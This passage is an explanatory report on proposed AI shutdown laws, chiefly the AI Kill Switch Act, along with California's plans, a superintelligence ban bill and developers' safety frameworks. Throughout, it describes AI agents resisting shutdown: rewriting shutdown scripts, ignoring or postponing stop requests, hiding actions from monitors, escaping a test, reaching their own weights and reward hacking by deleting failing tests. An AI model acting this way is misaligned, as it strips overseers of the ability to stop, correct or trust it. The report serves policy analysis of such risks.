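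Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

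The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If regulators treated each new model as a separate system, a model released in June would have no revenue from the year before, so its maker might not be covered during the model's first months. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill has the department revise the definitions every year.

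Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. An emergency order would then work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, which could range from slowing the system to shutting it down.
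3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
4. The department checks compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

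Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning about them, but the Secretary could act before receiving a report.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

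None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some invented cases show what the definitions would cover.

| What a covered system does | Is it a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its shutdown script during a laboratory test | No, because of the exemption for tests |
| Rewrites its shutdown script while working for a customer | Yes |
| Ignores a customer's stop request and carries on working | Unclear, since carrying on may not count as interference |
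| Keeps doing its assigned task after it should have stopped, at a cost of $50 million | Probably not |
| Does the same at a cost of $200 million | Yes, if neither its developer nor its operator intended this |

The bill is written mainly for the strong version of the argument, in which a system resists being stopped. It fits the weak version, in which a system simply fails to stop, less well. Mickey's broom pursues exactly the goal he gave it, so a flooded workshop would not obviously count as a loss of control. An agent like this would come under the bill only after it had done a great deal of damage. The third row of the table is also relevant, because most of the non-compliant agents in ShutdownMod postponed, refused or kept working rather than attacking a switch.

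The bill's exemption for tests might have left the Secretary with no power to act on the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

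The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. Each day's fine is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but less than a day's revenue for one that earns more than $7.3 billion, so the larger company could find it cheaper to pay than to shut down. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which might deter a large company more than the fine.

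### California's plans and the superintelligence ban

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that, among other things, asked a group of experts how companies and the state could make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the paper comparing reward functions to incomplete contracts.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out recommendations under which companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are proposals,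 so legislators would still have to write a law that defines an emergency and gives someone the power to declare one. Since several leading developers are based in California, a state order could cut off users worldwide.

Congress could limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not list shutdown orders, but much of the evidence for issuing one would come from audits and incident reports. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors published a revised outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no new bill text had followed. Lieu accepts that federal rules may replace weaker state rules but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

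Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

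Accounts differ on how the bill treats resistance to shutdown. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition includes resistance to shutdown, but the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would prohibit systems with that capability.

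The bill concerns what a system *can* do, while most shutdown tests measure what it *does*. Any agent that can edit files can edit a shutdown script if it has permission to. Claude Fable 5 almost never ignored an authenticated stop request in ShutdownMod, yet it presumably has the skill to interfere with one. Developers could hardly remove that skill without making the agent useless for programming, but they could train it not to interfere or block its access to the script. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to the whole bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

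### What developers have promised

Perez found that the leading developers' safety frameworks cover delaying or withholding future models but not halting running ones. Google DeepMind's framework has the company judge a model's risks before deployment and withhold the model if they are unacceptable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical, the framework's highest danger level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

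Such a halt may cover only some of the work on a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued to develop it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) gives more attention to interruption. Developers must make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every user. A regulator would want this kind of detail, but the standard assumes that a system can be interrupted and doesn't require anyone to make it interruptible.

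Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents applies to agents already running. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had undone some of a model's training in February, after finding reward hacking, and had frozen some training environments in April. It did not tell the public about either step at the time.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

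Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it is much less specific about the other two points.

The definition of loss of control is especially broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Reward hacking of this kind is common enough that the Secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would also be the first to judge whether it was.

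A definition that made officials wait for ten deaths would be too narrow, because they could do nothing about an agent that had disabled its monitoring but not yet hurt anyone. Lieu and Moran's bill lets them act on the sabotage or concealment itself. This is a sensible way to get an early warning, and a tighter definition of unintended goals would keep most of the benefit.

Officials also need a way to learn that something has gone wrong. Most of the laws in Perez's survey rely on the company concerned for this. In Europe, for example, the deployer must watch for risks using the provider's instructions. California and Connecticut protect some safety employees at AI developers who report a serious danger, which gives officials another source.

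The problem may get worse as developers use AI to assess AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that future systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments while also being good at deception, and recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such assessments. Perez replies that high standards offer little protection against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

### Mistaken and political shutdowns

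An official might shut down a system by mistake, or to punish a company that displeased the government. The June withdrawal shows why this is a concern, because the government disclosed no specific national security finding to justify its order. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

Lieu replies that a statute would supply such a process. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he calls for the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His bill improves on the June order because the Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, explain the shutdown order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sued. But the company would remain shut down while the case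 was pending, and the public might never see the evidence, since the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws.

A justified shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider this when writing the rules on shutdown capability, including whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Such a fallback would help a hospital whose records system ran on the model. However, the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the requirement to consider critical infrastructure, so in an emergency the hospital would depend on the Secretary's view of what is proportionate.

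### Attackers and resistant models

If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model with a remote off switch, an attacker could interrupt them all by forging one shutdown order. Perez therefore argues that any system for stopping AI must verify, outside the agent's control, who sent a command and whether that person has the authority to give it.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, opens with an imagined AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers, then attacks the power grid. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the related objection that clever models may disable the switch, hide their motives or copy themselves elsewhere.

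These objections are weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. As long as staff control those servers, they can take the actions in the bill, such as ending access or stopping output, whether or not the model complies. However, the bill doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown or prove in advance that it works, and the department would check a company's compliance only after ordering a stop. The Secretary's rules could add regular tests. Without them, a company might discover during an emergency that its shutdown doesn't work.

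The bill also doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that people run privately. It applies only to companies with large revenues from offering a system, and it exempts those that offer one solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Lieu has emphasised closed-weight models, which the bill can cover, and argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that they are already carrying out unauthorised hacks. That is a fair reason to start with them, but an order to stop one would become less useful as open-weight models caught up.

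### Stopping at several places, and starting again

Even an agent that uses a closed model usually depends on several companies. According to Perez, no law in force covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program, and none provides for stopping an agent at several places at once.

He illustrates the difficulty with the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses had to work together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything, because they would have quit.

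Perez proposes that, before an agent is deployed, the companies sharing its infrastructure agree on a plan for stopping it. In an emergency, a regulator could order any of them to interrupt a specified activity. Each order would give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the regulator showed it was still necessary. The proposal is more demanding than Lieu and Moran's bill, but it would be hard to apply to a deployment across several countries whose governments disagreed.

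The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, probably before it had found the fault, and 60 days to go to court. Regulators took about twenty months to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service. A developer that needed that long to repair its model would have no formal right under the bill to ask for permission to restart it.
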